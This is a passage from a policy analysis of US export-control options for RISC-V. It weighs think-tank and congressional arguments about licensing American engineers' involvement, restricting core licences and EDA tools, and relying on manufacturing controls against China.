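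In a narrower proposal, the Democratic senator Warner (2025) urged BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority over American firms' contributions to projects that companies on the Entity List help to run. His letter to BIS objected that two such companies, Huawei and Phytium, help to govern RISC-V International. The proposal would achieve little unless BIS first narrowed its exclusions for published material and standards work. But according to CSET, after controls on Huawei forced American firms out of telecoms standards bodies in 2019, BIS created an exception for standards work and later expanded it.

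Warner is right that Chinese organisations have a large share of the board seats, which come with premier membership. Cheung (2023), in *Examining China's Grand Strategy For RISC-V*, counted 12 Chinese and 7 American organisations among 22 premier members. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports 12 Chinese and 9 American ones out of 24 by 2025, so China's share had fallen slightly, from 55% to 50%. These figures are also better evidence of influence over the standard than of what Chinese engineers learn from Americans.

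A better argument for licensing is that engineers' experience is valuable and slow to acquire. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, opposes restrictions, but its *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024) says that firms typically need more than a decade to master the implementation of an instruction set. An American engineer who has spent that decade on fast cores could save a Chinese team months by telling it which approaches fail. She could do this during a joint project or over dinner after a standards meeting, without sending a file. A licence requirement would let BIS allow harmless exchanges and stop the valuable ones. It might be worthwhile even if it only delayed China's server processors by a year or two.

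CSIS quotes Serge Leef, a manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, as saying that RISC-V could let China "save 20 years of engineering and catch up to Western technology overnight".

Mitchell (2023), in *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, explains why someone might accept the damage that restrictions would do to American companies. He assumes that the cutting edge advances faster when freely available technology stays close to it, and that the leaders are more secure when that technology falls behind. A country should therefore favour openness and faster progress in calm times, but may prefer slower progress and a larger lead when war seems possible. Mitchell doesn't endorse restrictions, but he shows that their supporters could fully understand open technology and still want to restrict it.

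His reasoning doesn't fit RISC-V cores well. The most advanced public core, XiangShan, comes from Beijing, so Americans can't hold back the free alternative by keeping their own designs private. The reasoning fits software better, since American companies do much of the public work on compilers and Linux. In an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025), Jared Whitley, who has worked in the White House, the Senate and the defence industry, complains that Nvidia plans to bring its CUDA software to RISC-V processors. CUDA is a more plausible example of American help than the specification, though Whitley doesn't estimate how long Chinese companies would take to manage without it.

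### Has anyone measured the know-how?

Whitley writes that Chinese state agencies and sanctioned institutes put at least $50 million into RISC-V projects from 2018 to 2023, that start-ups there raised more than $1.1 billion, and that Chinese organisations have filed over 2,500 related patents. These figures don't show that Chinese teams depend on American engineers. If anything, a country with that much activity of its own should depend on them less.

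CSIS gives no calculation behind Leef's twenty-year figure. XiangShan is a rough check on both his claim and ITIF's. The project took seven years to reach a commercial server chip, which is less than ITIF's decade but still a long time. The team saved time by reusing American code, which supports Leef's general point. But that code was already public, so a licence requirement for private exchanges wouldn't have prevented its reuse.

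Cheung gives a more direct example of American involvement. In November 2019 a joint institute of Tsinghua University and Berkeley opened a RISC-V laboratory in Shenzhen under David Patterson, one of the American academics who helped create the architecture. The institute also ran twelve-week mentoring programmes. Chinese engineers must have learned something useful this way. But export rules exclude most teaching and published research, and Cheung doesn't estimate the laboratory's effect on any Chinese processor.

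Public repositories record who wrote each change, so an analyst could measure how much of GCC's RISC-V support came from engineers at American companies. But a licence requirement would mainly affect private advice, which leaves no such record.

### The case for staying involved

CSET, ITIF and CSIS all oppose driving American companies out of RISC-V's standards work. In a January 2024 CSET article, Jacob Feldgoise argued that RISC-V didn't yet threaten the AI-chip controls, because designers of AI chips usually create their own instruction sets. He also warned that restrictions could push start-ups abroad and send larger companies back to proprietary architectures. He proposed instead that the US encourage American firms to adopt RISC-V and help them take part in its development.

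ITIF mainly argues that standards meetings don't reveal sensitive technology. Participants discuss what an instruction should do, but they don't share how their companies make it fast. Anyone who contributes intellectual property to RISC-V must give it away, so companies have a good reason to keep their best ideas to themselves. This argument is convincing for formal contributions, but it doesn't rule out participants sharing sensitive information in informal conversations.

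ITIF also predicts that a ban would split RISC-V into an American version and one for everyone else. American chip makers would have to design for both, and compiler developers would probably prioritize the larger global market. Chinese companies would understand the global version better because they had helped write it.

That last point weakens ITIF's case a little, because if attending the meetings teaches Americans something useful about hardware design, it teaches Chinese engineers something too. The American hardware engineer bunnie accepts this in *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* and argues that Americans learn from every exchange, even with potential competitors. He adds that restrictions could force American companies to pay royalties to Arm, which isn't American. The case for participation therefore depends on the United States gaining more than it loses, which none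 of these authors tries to measure.

CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* also describes the alternative of restricting American involvement and subsidising domestic chip design to make RISC-V less competitive against Intel and Arm. CSIS prefers engagement, and its 2025 paper recommends more money for NIST, the US standards agency, along with university training and laboratories for testing RISC-V hardware. CSIS says that paper had no direct sponsor. RISC-V International and bunnie have a clear interest in keeping Americans involved, and ITIF's scepticism about Chinese processors rests partly on unnamed industry experts.

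### Controlling high-performance cores

Kevin Krewell, an analyst at TIRIAS Research, told The China Project that no government could keep the instruction set from China, but that the United States could stop SiFive from licensing high-performance cores there.

CSET's *A Growing Yard*, by Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, argues that if BIS keeps export controls on general-purpose processors with added matrix units, it should also consider controlling the instruction-set and core licences that a Chinese company would need to design its own. Otherwise the company could get around the ban on the chip by licensing the core. Feldgoise and Dohmen analysed over 900 AI chip products, including some of these processors. Three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full export licence for China, and 13 Intel Xeons appeared to qualify for a faster procedure. The proposal doesn't contradict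 Feldgoise's article on the standard, because confidential cores are a different layer.

Their figures show that some processors exceed the limits, but not that Chinese designers need foreign cores to match them. They write that processors rely "almost exclusively" on designs from Intel, AMD, Arm or a RISC-V vendor. That is less true now that Chinese companies can choose between several domestic cores and XiangShan. Controlling instruction-set licences could even backfire by making RISC-V, which doesn't require a licence, more attractive.

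Export controls 3E001 and 3E002 may already cover much of the proposal. A broader control would mainly add ordinary cores, for which Chinese companies have the most substitutes. Feldgoise and Dohmen expect restrictions on processors to send revenue to Chinese designers, and note that Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. They disclose that they advise the law firm Covington & Burling on semiconductor policy.

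### Design tools

Experts cited in *Tech war* (Che, 2022) warned that RISC-V wouldn't protect Chinese companies from all American sanctions, because the United States dominates EDA. Kleinhans (2022) expected Chinese suppliers to offer alternative EDA tools for particular design steps or types of chip, but not to have a viable alternative for the entire design process before 2030.

The evidence since then mostly supports him. Stewart Randall estimates in TechNode's *China's EDA tool restrictions* (2025) that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had about 80% of Chinese EDA sales in 2025, down from over 90% in 2019. If their share kept falling at that rate, they would still have about 70% in 2030 or 2031. China has at least 60 EDA companies, but the products that have passed customers' trials are mainly for analogue chips or older processes. Randall works for a consultancy that helps Western technology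 firms expand in East Asia, so he has a reason to stress how much China needs those firms.

Kharon reports that some Chinese start-ups use hacked American tools, which don't appear in sales figures. China's real dependence on American tools may therefore be higher than 80%, but a sales ban would have less effect on the companies that use hacked copies.

Dallas (2024) has a more basic objection to inferring leverage from market share, arguing that withholding EDA software works only if the supply chain is linear and China needs the final product for its strategic aims. A 7-nanometre RISC-V processor meets the first condition reasonably well, because its designer can't skip the layout. The second is more doubtful, because a Chinese cloud company might use an Arm or Intel-compatible processor instead, or buy more servers with slower chips.

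A long ban could also become less effective over time. Randall explains that EDA tools improve when customers use them and find bugs, so a ban would give Chinese suppliers the practice they lack. Reinsch and Junusova likewise argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (October 2025) that controls encourage China to replace American design tools, though they consider workforce shortages and weak enforcement more prevalent threats to US economic security than this substitution. CSIS published their paper with funding from Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and SEMI ESDA, an EDA industry group, all of which have an interest in the rules on sales to China.

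### Manufacturing

ITIF opposes restrictions on the standard but points out that the United States can apply its manufacturing controls to RISC-V chips as it does to any others. It argues that without the most advanced foundries, China won't match foreign processors even if its designs are as good. The performance figures for RISC-V cores are consistent with this argument.

Congress has also turned to manufacturing. By August 2026, the House committee that warned about RISC-V in 2023 was pressing BIS to confirm that its foundry rule still applied (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). A bill introduced in April 2026 would ban American firms from selling certain advanced chipmaking tools to China or servicing them there, and would seek matching restrictions from the Netherlands and Japan. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) says the bill would cut off the most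 important components that China lacks.

Rhodium Group's scenarios support the focus on factories, at least for AI. In them, if controls are strict, the American lead in 2030 depends largely on China's own chip production. But the scenarios cover total AI computing power, so they can't show how many server processors China would lose.

Export controls give less leverage over older processes. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China now has about half the world's capacity for mature chips. A Chinese company can therefore have a simple RISC-V controller made in China, whatever TSMC's rules are. Randall warns that China would struggle to make even these chips if it lost all imported tools, materials and equipment, but that would take a far broader embargo than any of the RISC-V proposals.

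### Chinese assessments

Chinese experts present RISC-V as protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers. Cheung quotes Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who says open-source technology can eliminate or reduce the risk of embargoes and interrupted supplies. That is true of the instruction set, but Chinese sources still describe other layers as dependent on foreign suppliers. VeriSilicon warns investors that it could lose Synopsys and Cadence as suppliers, and Securities Daily called foundry capacity the industry's most urgent constraint.

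Chinese EDA companies are more optimistic about their own layer. A marketing director at Empyrean said in 2025, while the American ban on tool sales was helping him find customers, that the company aimed to join the top tier of suppliers, according to TechNode. The EDA companies' customers seem less confident. In *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, Ning (2025) described the end of the ban as a relief to them.

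### Disputes about facts and about costs

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but others are about what price is worth paying.

| Question | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How much do Chinese RISC-V teams rely on private American advice? | Fact | Anecdotes |
| Would losing foreign cores slow Chinese designers? | Fact | Performance scores, mostly simulated or from vendors |
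| When could Chinese tools lay out a competitive 7-nanometre processor? | Fact | Market shares and forecasts, but no public test |
| How much American progress is worth giving up for a larger lead? | Cost | Data can inform the choice but not make it |
| Should BIS use export controls as a bargaining tool? | Cost | One successful exchange in 2025 |

Suppose researchers found that requiring Americans to get licenses would delay Chinese server cores by six months and cost American firms a tenth of their RISC-V business. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan soon might readily accept that, but ITIF, which worries mainly about American competitiveness, probably wouldn't.

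The 2025 ban on EDA sales caused a similar disagreement. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China agreed to issue licences for rare earths in exchange for an end to the new American controls, so the ban worked as a bargaining tool. However, CSIS considers the ban outside the proper scope of export controls.
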